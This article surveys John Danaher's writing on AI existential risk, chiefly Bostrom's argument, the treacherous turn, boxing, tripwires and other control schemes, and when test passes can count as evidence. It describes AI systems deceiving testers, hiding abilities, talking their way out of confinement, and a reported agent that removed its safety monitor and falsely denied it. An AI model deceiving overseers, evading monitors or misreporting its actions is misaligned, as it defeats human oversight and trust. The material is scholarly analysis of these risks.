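# John Danaher on existential risk from artificial intelligence

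## Danaher's 2014 reading of Bostrom's case for AI catastrophe

John Danaher is an Irish philosopher and legal academic who writes about the ethics of new technologies, including the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. He is a senior lecturer and associate professor in the School of Law at the University of Galway, which he joined from Keele University in July 2014. He also has a blog and a podcast, both called *Philosophical Disquisitions*. Catastrophe is a fairly small part of his work. *Dr. John Danaher*, a profile by the Irish software research centre Lero, lists social robots, human enhancement and the future of work among his subjects, and his books include *Automation and Utopia* (2019).

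Danaher's main early statement on AI catastrophe is a series of blog posts from July and August 2014 about *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Until the book came out, people had argued about the subject mostly on internet forums, and the index to the series, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), called a sober academic treatment "something of a relief". Danaher had read large parts of the book, though not all of it, and he meant to understand its arguments more than to criticise them. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) still described it as the most comprehensive treatment available. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

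Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to the future of intelligent life from Earth. A superintelligence is an artificial system much better than humans at achieving its goals in nearly all domains. "Intelligence" here is skill at finding means to ends, regardless of whether the ends are good. Danaher gives the example of a person who longs to count every blade of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call that person irrational, but an economist would not have to if the person had consistent preferences and acted on them. Bostrom's notion of intelligence is close to the economist's notion of rationality, but it also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

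### The argument in six steps

Bostrom does not set out his argument formally. Danaher does so in the third post of the series and restates it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014). In paraphrase it runs:

1. First mover thesis: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence.
2. Orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake), so nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will be benevolent.
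3. Instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources without limit.
4. Interim conclusion: the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike any human's, and would probably have reason to keep acquiring resources.
5. Human beings consist of useful resources, such as atoms, and depend on many others to survive.
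6. Conclusion: the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to think such a machine is possible, since greater skill at planning would not make it lose interest in paperclips. Instrumental convergence explains why it would seek metal, energy and, given good enough technology, matter of any kind. The first mover thesis explains why nobody could stop it, since it would have no rivals of equal strength with whom it might have to bargain. It would harm humans without malice, because their bodies and farmland are also matter it could use.

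Danaher calls the argument "highly speculative". Its conclusion is only about what the machine could do and includes no probability, although he reads Bostrom's chapter title, "Is the default outcome doom?", as a question about what is likely.

In the second post, Danaher looks more closely at convergence, likening convergent means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, helps in almost every environment, so unrelated lineages keep evolving it. Bostrom's examples of convergent means are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He argues that even a modest goal gives an agent reason to build backups and defences around whatever it has achieved, which could use up a great many resources. This is his answer to those who might expect a machine to be less greedy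 than people, who often accumulate possessions for status.

Danaher questioned whether Bostrom's argument is consistent. Bostrom allows that an agent might change its final goals, for example to win the trust of partners. Danaher found this odd, and thought the agent would simply pretend to change its goals while keeping its real ones. He added that if final goals change so easily, they are less stable and less overriding than Bostrom assumes elsewhere in the argument. Bostrom had already partly answered this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If partners can inspect an agent's goals, pretending will not work, and the agent gains only by really changing them. This explains why an agent might change its final goals, but it does not resolve the inconsistency.

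### Testing and the treacherous turn

An obvious reply to the argument is that developers would first test the machine in a closed environment (a "box"), watch it over many trials and release it only once it proved safe, much as engineers test self-driving car software. Danaher called this the safety test objection in 2014 and the empirical testing objection in 2015. It leaves the argument's premises in place and offers a way to avoid the outcome.

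Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, an AI's switch from cooperative behaviour while weak or under test to hostile behaviour once humans can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in the box is a convergent means, so an unfriendly machine that wants to get out will behave as well as a friendly one. Danaher compares the unfriendly machine to a pool shark who deliberately loses a few games before the big bet. Bostrom also describes stranger versions, in which a machine might encourage its own destruction if it expected the engineers to build a successor with the same goals, or might have no plan while under test and only later discover a treacherous way to reach its goal.

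Danaher granted that all this is conceivable but objected that the answer has "pretty profound epistemic costs". If it works, no amount of evidence could rule out a future turn, and someone could already have built a dangerous AI that is hiding its abilities. He expected Bostrom, whom he described as a Bayesian, to say that a mass of reassuring evidence should make us heavily discount the danger. He could not find that qualification in the chapter and was left unsure whether Bostrom accepts these consequences.

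Bayes' rule helps to locate the disagreement, although Danaher does not use it. If a harmless system passes a test almost every time, and a hostile system that understands the test passes just as often, then a pass does not change the odds between the two, however often the test is repeated. A pass is evidence of harmlessness only if a hostile system fails more often than a harmless one, perhaps because it cannot yet see through the test. So the evidence Danaher had in mind does count for weaker systems, but may not count for the ones Bostrom fears. The same reasoning limits what Bostrom gets from the treacherous turn. It can stop good behaviour from lowering the probability of hostility, but it cannot raise that probability, so the case for thinking hostility likely in the first place must still come from the premises about goals. Danaher developed his complaint in the 2015 paper, which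 compares Bostrom's argument with one that some religious philosophers make about God and evil.

### Good goals and control

Developers might also try to give the machine benevolent goals from the start. Danaher calls this the careful programming objection and reports two replies to it. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has worked with Bostrom, who argues that human value is fragile. On his view, a goal system that is 90% right may not secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% like the right person.

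Bostrom bases his argument on the ways a machine could pursue a goal that its programmers did not intend. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is still the smile, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant mainly to appear cooperative. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". Limiting the goal, for example to a million paperclips, does not obviously help. The machine can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it always has some reason to make more, or to build ever larger computers to check. Bostrom also doubts that telling it to stop at 95% confidence would solve the problem, because it might reach 95% by a route that no human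 would have chosen. He also worries that the machine might create and mistreat conscious simulated beings inside itself, though Danaher treats this as less important.

Danaher wrote, "I don't know what to make of all this." Bostrom seemed to him to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities became. Yet he thought Bostrom might be right to do so, since things that look outlandish now could become probable once an advanced AI exists. He found it hard to pin down the modal standard, the standard a claim about what is possible or probable must meet before it should affect belief or action. In the case of the smiling machine, it is easy to show that the instruction permits a horrible reading, but whether a real system would act on that reading depends on how engineers build it. Danaher mentions that the critic Richard Loosemore attacks Bostrom's side on this point, but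 does not pursue the criticism.

The remaining hope is to control the AI. In the fifth post, republished on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher explains control as a principal–agent problem, like the one shareholders have with managers, who act on their behalf but have their own interests and information. A superintelligent agent may also outthink its principal, so Bostrom wants safeguards in place before the machine becomes that capable.

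Several of the safeguards restrict what the machine can do. It could be isolated, but somebody has to read its answers, and it might talk that person into letting it out. Limiting its hardware speed or data could leave it useless if the limits are too tight, or dangerous if they are too loose. Tripwires would shut a project down at the first sign of new abilities, unless impatient developers weakened them. The scheme Danaher found most interesting rewards the machine with secret strings of numbers that it values above everything else. The first string is worth 99% of all the reward it could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. After two strings, only a ten-thousandth of the total is left, so a long plot would gain the machine almost nothing, while misconduct would put the next reward at risk. Bostrom still worries that the machine might distrust the people who hold the strings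 and take dangerous precautions against their mistakes, and that people might be unable to tell whether its work was doing them good.

Danaher put more of his own thinking into *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), on ways to give a machine good motives. As lawyers know well, no one who drafts rules foresees every case. A robot that must never let a human come to harm, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, might put everyone into a coma. Every known moral theory likewise has counterexamples, such as the consequentialist surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs, and a machine may lack the intuitions that make people recoil. Danaher had drawn this point the year before from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. IEET republished his opening post on that paper. The post describes their "Golem Genie", a being that will rigidly apply, throughout the universe, whatever moral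 principles someone gives it. Danaher wrote there that he was not yet sure about the risks.

The other proposals in the sixth post are little better. A machine built only to answer questions might still seek vast resources to make sure of its answers. If developers gave a machine a procedure for working out its own ethics, a small error in the procedure could be disastrous. Enhancing a human mind instead might magnify the person's flaws, and even a kind person might conclude, once enhanced, that annihilating humanity was the best outcome. Danaher had put off an overall verdict on Bostrom's argument until he had gone through the proposals for control, but he gives none in the sixth post, which closes with a remark that the series may end there.

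### Doubts about orthogonality

Danaher questioned orthogonality more than any other premise, and he began before Bostrom's book appeared. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he set out what he calls the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and moral beliefs motivate the agents who hold them. Accurate moral beliefs forbid certain goals, presumably including turning people into paperclips, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to have those goals.

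The weak point is the claim that beliefs motivate action, which David Hume denied because he held that only desires do. Bostrom preferred not to rely on Hume. He suggested that an agent's desires might be strong enough to override its moral beliefs, that high intelligence might not bring such beliefs with it, or that a machine might have nothing like beliefs and desires. Danaher was unimpressed by these suggestions in 2012. He thought a moral belief that motivates at all would motivate strongly, and the idea of a mind without beliefs and desires seemed to him to restate the orthogonality thesis.

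Danaher's sharpest criticism concerned the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers the man irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be highly intelligent, because intelligence means only skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Danaher called that a "dubious definitional game", since he suspected that anyone with those skills would be unable to sustain such an attitude. He admitted that nobody is likely to know until someone builds such an agent. His background inclined him to this suspicion, as his doctoral thesis had defended the view that moral facts come directly out of practical reasoning.

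Danaher had softened his position by July 2014. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), he noted that humans would guide the early development of AI and would presumably want it to have true beliefs. But he found it hard to refute the more limited claim that great intelligence need not bring true beliefs about morality. He was still inclined to accept some version of the motivating belief objection. Since its truth was uncertain and the stakes were high, he concluded that we should proceed "as if" orthogonality were true. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, he again expressed doubt about orthogonality, saying he had "some sympathy" for the idea that intelligence and benevolence go together. If there are objectively verifiable moral truths, he wrote, a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover them and act on them.

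Bostrom argued in 2012 that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if there are objective moral facts and fully grasping them motivates anyone who does so. An agent might plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Predicting what a system will do requires knowing how well it plans, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality can still be very powerful. This is a good reply to the footnote because it shifts the question from whether moral truth exists to whether the skill that makes a planner dangerous also brings moral understanding. Danaher suspected in 2012 that it might, but neither he nor Bostrom had evidence from actual machines to settle the question.

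Even if the orthogonality thesis were false, people would not clearly be safe. Danaher observed in 2012 that a machine with benign final goals could still adopt harmful means, so instrumental convergence might be enough to support Bostrom's argument. He made an exception for the case in which intelligence leads agents towards moral beliefs, since such agents might necessarily be friendly. In 2014 he qualified this exception, noting that human safety would then depend on what the moral truth turned out to be.

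## The 2015 comparison between AI doomsayers and sceptical theists

Danaher developed his complaint about the treacherous turn into *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, published in *Minds and Machines* in April 2015. The paper focuses on Bostrom's claim that an AI's good behaviour in tests does not show that it has good intentions. Some religious philosophers argue in a similar way to explain why God permits suffering. Critics say this creates serious problems for them, and Danaher asks whether Bostrom faces the same problems.

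People who compare worries about AI risk with religion usually mean to mock them, as in the phrase "Rapture of the nerds", but Danaher says he writes "from a position of sympathy" and hopes to "debug" Bostrom's reasoning to make it stronger. He grants Bostrom's premises for the sake of argument, though he thinks some of them are open to criticism, and he says legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive his argument. He knew the religious side of the comparison well, having published an article on sceptical theism the year before.

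### The problem of evil

The problem of evil is the classic argument against the existence of God. In its logical form, it holds that God and evil cannot both exist. Danaher uses the evidential form, which concludes only that God's existence is improbable:

1. Some suffering seems to serve no greater good.
2. So some suffering probably serves no greater good.
3. A God who was all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good would not allow such suffering.
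4. So God probably does not exist.

The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argues that there is probably no greater good that requires the deer's pain, because no one can think of one.

Sceptical theists reject the step from 1 to 2 without claiming to know what the deer's suffering is for. They say that humans know too little to judge, because the goods and evils people are aware of may not be representative of all those that exist, which God would know. Similarly, a beginner at chess who sees no point in a grandmaster's move has little reason to think it pointless.

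Critics reply that this doubt extends much further than sceptical theists want. Rob Lovering argues that it undermines every argument for God's existence, since each relies on some claim about what God would do. Erik Wielenberg argues that it leaves believers unable to tell whether God is lying to them. Danaher gives most space to the charge of moral paralysis. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. Nearly everyone would say that the walker should free the child and call an ambulance, but critics say a sceptical theist has no good reason to think so. A rescue might prevent a greater good if the suffering is necessary for it, but walking on would permit a terrible evil if it is not. God could have stepped in and has not, and nobody knows why, so the walker cannot tell whether the suffering is necessary.

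The critics think no one should walk on. They want sceptical theists to see that their reply conflicts with beliefs they are far more sure of, and to give the reply up. Some sceptical theists have tried to show they can avoid these consequences. Danaher takes no side in that dispute.

### The same move in Bostrom's argument

Those who would test an AI in a closed environment also reason from how things seem to how they are. The machine has seemed benevolent in many varied trials, so it probably is benevolent. Bostrom blocks this inference with the treacherous turn. Danaher matches the two debates point by point:

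| | Sceptical theism | Bostrom's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at stake | God exists | A superintelligence could cause human extinction |
| Objection | Some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is | The AI seems safe in tests, so it probably is |
| Reply | God may have reasons that humans cannot grasp | The AI may have plans that humans cannot detect |
| Alleged cost | Moral paralysis | Deep suspicion of every AI |

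He admits several differences. God has unlimited power and knowledge, whereas a superintelligence would only have far more than humans do. God is supposed to have created the universe, so everything in it is some evidence of his character, but nothing similar holds for a machine. Sceptical theists argue that apparent evils don't show that God isn't good, while Bostrom argues that an AI's apparent good behaviour doesn't show that it is safe. Belief in God also affects nearly everything else a person believes, whereas doubts about AI affect only how people understand and deal with AI, though Danaher thinks the harm there could still be large.

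Bostrom explains away good appearances, and this matters more than Danaher allows. The walker in the woods has to choose between two acts and cannot tell which is worse. A developer who cannot tell whether a machine is safe can leave it in the box, and has reason to, because a delay can be ended later but a catastrophic release cannot be undone. This kind of doubt leads to caution rather than paralysis, though caution means people lose whatever good the machine would have done.

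The comparison also depends on how far Bostrom's doubt extends. In 2014, Danaher was unsure whether any amount of evidence would satisfy Bostrom. In the paper he still answers "Maybe", but gives four reasons for thinking that none would. First, Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI. Second, he fears that designers made overconfident by past experience will overlook it. Third, he warns against interpreting it too narrowly, and describes forms of deception that humans might be unable to follow. Fourth, he holds that a catastrophe this large deserves to be taken seriously even if it is improbable. Danaher adds in a footnote that this does not apply to infinitesimal probabilities, but that a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough, given the stakes.

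The point about improbable catastrophes does not support Danaher's interpretation. Someone can accept the evidence that tests have cut a risk from 20% to 5% and still refuse to release the machine because 5% is too much. Sceptical theists go further and deny that suffering's apparent pointlessness is any evidence that it really is pointless. The best support for Danaher comes from Bostrom's passages on concealment. In one, the programmers secretly monitor the machine's internal workings, and the machine realises that they might be doing so and adjusts its thinking.

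### Two opposite conclusions

A deceptive machine could "play nice", showing all its abilities but behaving well, or "play dumb", hiding how capable it is. Danaher finds playing dumb more troubling. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment after a machine realises it needs to deceive people and before it hides that realisation. Nobody had been watching for that moment, and Danaher doubts that anyone knows what it would look like. This explains his earlier worry that a dangerous AI might already exist. His examples are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. For all anyone knew, they were waiting for people to let them onto the roads and into the hospitals.

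Danaher builds two arguments on this. One is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an idea because it has absurd consequences:

1. If an idea commits people to absurd beliefs, they ought to abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs.
3. So they ought to abandon or revise the treacherous turn.

Danaher defends premise 2 in two ways. First, engineers constantly predict a system's future performance from its past performance, and this has worked reasonably well so far, so it seems absurd to stop trusting such judgements. Second, he thinks Bostrom's position amounts to David Hume's doubt about induction, applied to AI. Hume argued that nobody can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow merely because it has always risen before. Danaher concedes that Hume was right in a sense, but says that people rightly ignore the point in everyday life. Perhaps they should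 also ignore the suggestion that an AI's safe record is no evidence of how it will behave in future. He concludes that AI could still be dangerous, and even deceptive, but that people could place more trust in careful testing and worry less about Bostrom's stranger scenarios.

The other argument is that if Bostrom is right, people should be much more worried than even he seems to be. His scenarios look outlandish to humans, but humans are familiar only with the narrow range of things that beings like them can do. They don't know how a superintelligence would reason, or how likely it would be to try what Bostrom describes. If so, they cannot dismiss his scenarios as absurd or rely on tests. Danaher concludes that people should then shut down all existing AI projects and hope that none has already produced a treacherous machine.

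He adds that one difference from theism strengthens this argument. A believer can look for signs of God's intentions in everything that exists, while developers see a machine only in an artificial box, so there is more reason to be sceptical about the machine than about God. He also considers the objection that AI is worth the risk for the good it could do. He replies that people can tell whether a machine benefits them now, but if it may be acting on a long-term plan, they cannot know whether it will be good for them in the end.

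Danaher endorses neither argument. Both start from the claim that anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously must be deeply suspicious of AI in general. People who are certain that such suspicion is absurd will reject the treacherous turn, while people who find the treacherous turn convincing will accept the suspicion. The choice between the arguments depends on what the modal standard should be. Danaher calls the standard in the AI debate "absurdly low" when presenting the reductio, because merely possible scenarios influence the debate so heavily. He suggests when presenting the a fortiori argument that a low standard may be appropriate for a mind so unlike ours. He concludes that the participants in the debate need to settle this question.

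Neither argument includes much about probability, which weakens both. It is not absurd to think there was a one-in-a-billion chance that Watson was hiding something, but it would have been absurd to close IBM's laboratory because of it. Not knowing how a superintelligence would reason also doesn't make hostile deception likely. Justifying a measure as drastic as ending AI research requires some estimate of how likely the danger is.

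### What repeated tests can establish

A calculation with invented numbers, which is not Danaher's, shows how much tests can reveal about a system's safety. Suppose that 90% of the systems a developer might build are safe, 7% are openly hostile, and 3% are hostile but deceptive. Safe systems pass any given test 95% of the time, and so do deceptive systems, because they recognise the test. Openly hostile systems pass 50% of the time. Before any testing, the chance that the developer's system is hostile is 10%.

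If the results of the tests are independent of one another, the chance of hostility after *n* passes in a row is

(0.07 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.03 × 0.95ⁿ) ÷ (0.07 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.93 × 0.95ⁿ).

This gives 6.9% after one pass, 4.3% after three, 3.5% after five and about 3.2% after ten. It then stays at about 3.2%, because the developer has practically ruled out open hostility and further passes cannot distinguish deceptive systems from safe ones. The chance that the system is deceptive has risen slightly, from 3% to 3.2%.

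So the tests eliminate about two-thirds of the risk and should not be ignored, but they cannot eliminate the rest. How much is left depends mostly on how common deceptive systems were to begin with, which these tests do not reveal. If only about 1 system in 10,000 were deceptive, the risk would level off at roughly 1 in 9,000. The remaining 3.2% risk is below the 5% in Danaher's footnote, but he gives 5% as an example of a risk that may be large enough to matter and does not say that smaller risks are acceptable.

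The doubt that remains differs from Hume's. Hume's doubt applies to every inference from past to future, and no further observation can reduce it, since learning from an observation requires the same kind of inference. It also gives no particular reason to expect that the sun will fail to rise. The developer does have a particular reason for doubt, because some systems may recognise the test and benefit from passing it. Danaher notes that Bostrom's doubt concerns only AI, but he does not consider how much less absurd this makes it.

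Other evidence can reduce the developer's doubt. The developer might examine the system's internal workings, use tests that it cannot recognise, or study it early in training, before it can deceive anyone. Suppose an internal examination flags 60% of deceptive systems and 5% of safe ones. If a system has passed the ten tests and the examination does not flag it, the chance that it is hostile falls from 3.2% to about 1.4%. Bostrom could reply that a sufficiently clever machine would disguise its internal workings too. If the disguise were perfect, the examination would flag deceptive systems no more often than safe ones, and the figure would stay at 3.2%. The disagreement is then about whether developers can find evidence that the machine cannot fake.

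### Replies and later evidence

In an early reply, Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, told Danaher that the paper was unfair to Bostrom, because people know a lot about how existing AI systems work and can be fairly confident that none of them is secretly plotting. Danaher conceded the point in a summary of the paper on the IEET website, writing that he had been "pushing things too far". He still suspected that nobody knows what to look for, so that people who seriously tried to build a superintelligence could easily create a treacherous one without realising it.

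The concession weakens both of Danaher's arguments. The reductio loses its most absurd consequence, that Watson might have been plotting, and the a fortiori argument no longer gives much reason to stop work on systems that engineers understand well. In the summary, he also says more mildly that people should "seriously consider" shutting the projects down.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom's kind of thinking about AI has strongly influenced him, replied on his blog in June 2015. He at first thought the comparison unfair because sceptical theists believe that humanity is in a hopeless position now, whereas Bostrom describes a position it might be in one day, and one can predict such a future without undermining one's present reasoning. But when he came to the passage about machines that might already be hiding, he called the parallel "highly worrying" and did not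 know what to make of it. Sotala's point largely supports Häggström's first reaction, at least for the systems of 2015. In a 2017 footnote, Häggström credited Danaher with drawing attention to how rarely anyone had asked what evidence there is that a superintelligence does not already exist.

Neither reply appeared in a journal. A decade later, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that hardly any scholarly work had yet criticised the case for existential risk rigorously and systematically.

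Sotala's reassurance is harder to extend to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, some of which behave differently when they recognise a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that current systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn. It lists the necessary abilities as deceiving people, understanding one's own circumstances and planning strategically. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had removed a safety monitor while moving a program and then falsely told the user that it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said that this might be a "benign" case of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. This false denial is far from a treacherous turn, which requires a hostile goal and a plan to wait, but it makes premise 2 of the reductio less convincing.

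The a fortiori argument has also lost some of its force, because tests still catch misbehaviour. After internal tests, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users about its work. It is uncertain how much reassurance this gives about the models that pass, since developers cannot count the deceptive models their tests miss.

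## Automation, algorithmic government and conditional optimism, 2016 to 2022

After his paper on the treacherous turn, Danaher wrote mostly about machines that do roughly what people want, and about what people may lose by depending on them. He mentioned superintelligence in this work mainly to set it aside. He did not estimate the probability of catastrophe in his main papers from these years, and his choice of subjects is not evidence that he thought it unlikely.

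### Government by algorithm

Danaher uses the term "algocracy", which he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. A tax authority, for example, might use software to search financial records and choose whom to audit. An official could order each search, supervise a system that runs by itself, or leave everything to the software. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher says he uses the word neutrally and does not mean computers seizing power to serve their own interests. "Something of that sort may be possible in the future", he writes, citing Bostrom in a footnote, but he is concerned with a more mundane phenomenon that already exists.

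He worries about legitimacy, which a public decision-making process needs if it is to exercise authority over people rightfully. He thinks legitimacy depends partly on how good the decisions are and partly on how the process treats people. His model is an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If only good outcomes mattered, and some people knew better than others how to achieve them, those people should rule. Estlund rejects this because a government owes its citizens reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks the same problem arises when governments defer to algorithms because the algorithms get better results. His argument, in paraphrase, is:

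1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. Workers know that the system saves space, but they cannot find anything without it. In government, he thinks, citizens must be able to examine and dispute the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it picks them out. This is hard to arrange because companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, programmers often cannot explain what a machine-learning system has done, and each new algorithm interacts with many others.

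Danaher does not conclude that governments should scrap these systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find patterns that officials miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since designers can build their own biases into a program.

He looks instead for ways to keep people involved, and finds problems with each. European law already gave people some right to human review of automated decisions, but ordinary citizens would need experts to explain the algorithms to them, which brings back rule by those who know best. Danaher had proposed using biomedical enhancement to improve citizens' reasoning, but he now rejects this as a solution on its own, because even the most able humans could not follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data. Personal AI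 assistants might only make people more deferential. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, top players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. He thinks combining legal review with enhancement offers the best hope, but doubts the technology will arrive in time.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity does not remove legitimacy by itself, but does when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations, and algorithms do not seem to have such obligations. This is a fair challenge to Danaher's first premise, but it matters less where officials still adopt the system and enforce its decisions, because they do have obligations to the public.

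The paper describes how people could lose control of government without any machine becoming hostile or superintelligent. Danaher treats this as a problem of legitimacy. If the loss were permanent and severe enough, it might also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, though Danaher does not make that claim.

### A passive humanity

Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2017) extends the worry to the rest of life. A moral agent takes responsibility for its actions, while a moral patient can be harmed or benefited but does not direct its own moral life. Danaher thinks people will always be both but may use their agency less and less. Machines are replacing paid workers, officials approve recommendations they do not understand, and digital assistants increasingly guide choices about dating and health. People who lose one outlet for their agency can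 turn to another, but together these trends could leave them with few. He compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots look after people who have become too passive to do anything for themselves.

Danaher says this argument requires "less fanciful speculation" about intelligent machines than is common among AI doomsayers. He also says the crisis "will not lead to our extinction or annihilation". That remark is about this particular threat, so it does not rule out extinction from other causes.

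In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) objects that Danaher cannot set aside the question of whether AI will be friendly. Machines that could replace every worker could also replace police officers and soldiers, and so could attack people. If the machines were hostile, people would have to fight back, which would exercise their agency, or die. Chan adds that a machine flexible enough to replace political leaders might also be flexible enough to adopt hostile aims.

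Danaher's forecast assumes that the machines stay friendly or neutral, and he gives no argument for this. But he predicts a massive reduction in human workers, not their complete replacement, and does not think it requires one highly flexible machine. In *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, a FUTURES Podcast interview about his 2019 book, he describes many narrow systems, each good at particular tasks. Together they could take over a great deal of work without having aims of their own. Chan also doubts that most people would let assistants run their lives. He notes that many readers of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any desired experience say they would refuse to plug in, but admits that they might give in when actually tempted.

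### *Automation and Utopia*

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is more hopeful about some of the same trends. The book defends four propositions:

1. The automation of work is possible and desirable, because work is bad for most people most of the time.
2. The automation of life outside work threatens well-being, meaning and flourishing.
3. A "cyborg utopia", in which people integrate themselves with machines, might reduce this threat, but its practical and ethical risks make it less desirable than it first appears.
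4. A "virtual utopia", in which people retreat to worlds sustained by technology, might also reduce the threat, and there are strong reasons to prefer it.

Danaher defines work as activity that people do for pay or in the hope of pay. He thinks people could lose work and still have worthwhile lives, provided they find meaning elsewhere. He worries instead that automation outside work would block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate people and leave them passive. His virtual utopia includes more than life in a headset. He told FUTURES Podcast that conversations and emotions in a simulated world can be real, and that much of ordinary life already takes place in artificial environments.

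The book opens with the claim that human obsolescence is imminent. Danaher defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and Vector's review, *Automation and Utopia*, quotes his explanation that it is "not a state of nonexistence or death". He admitted on the podcast that the opening was partly hyperbole. Neither superintelligence nor extinction is among the five threats he lists, and neither appears in the chapter titles the publisher lists with *The Autumn of Humanity*, the book's first chapter.

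Existential risk does come up in the book's discussion of cyborgs in space. Danaher explained on the podcast that humanity will eventually have to leave Earth to survive, and may need to do so sooner, and that people must exist to flourish. He then described an opposing argument by Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres. Torres argues that colonists on different planets would evolve apart and come to fear each other, and that they might attack first because no authority could keep the peace. Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonisation. Danaher found some of this "fanciful and speculative". He thought great distances might reduce conflict, and pointed out that staying on Earth has existential risks too.

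### The interview with Torres

Torres was also a guest on Danaher's podcast. The episode, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, is about people who might want to kill everyone and technologies that could let them do it. Its outline includes a case for mass surveillance and a case for government by a benevolent superintelligence.

Several headings in Danaher's show notes look like his challenges to Torres. He asks why people should not simply stop creating dangerous technologies and why anyone would advocate something "so fantastical". He also asks whether giving up technology is any more fantastical than building a benevolent AI, and whether the dispute is just one between techno-optimists and techno-pessimists. Asking these questions does not commit him to an answer. In his introduction he calls the discussion fascinating and "potentially terrifying".

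Government by superintelligence would be an extreme form of algocracy. Hardly anyone could understand its decisions, so by Danaher's 2016 argument it would lack legitimacy even if it kept everyone alive. But he thinks outcomes matter too, so he could accept some loss of participation if that were the only way to prevent extinction. In the 2016 paper, he says people must weigh such losses against the benefits, but he doesn't say how much participation they should give up.

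### What techno-optimism requires

Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), examines the attitude behind that last question to Torres. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. A stance involves commitment as well as belief. The definition covers technology as a whole, and an optimist may have the present or the future in mind. Danaher gives three examples of how strong the stance can be, though people can combine the elements in other ways:

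| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | Important, but not decisive |

Anyone arguing for techno-optimism has to defend four premises. The facts premise describes how things are or will be, and the values premise gives the standards for judging them. The evaluation premise is that, by those standards, the good probably prevails. The technology premise is that technology probably plays a key role in this. In *Enlightenment Now*, for example, Steven Pinker uses facts on subjects including life expectancy, poverty and disease to argue that life has improved greatly. He gives technology much of the credit, but regards reason and science as the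 underlying causes.

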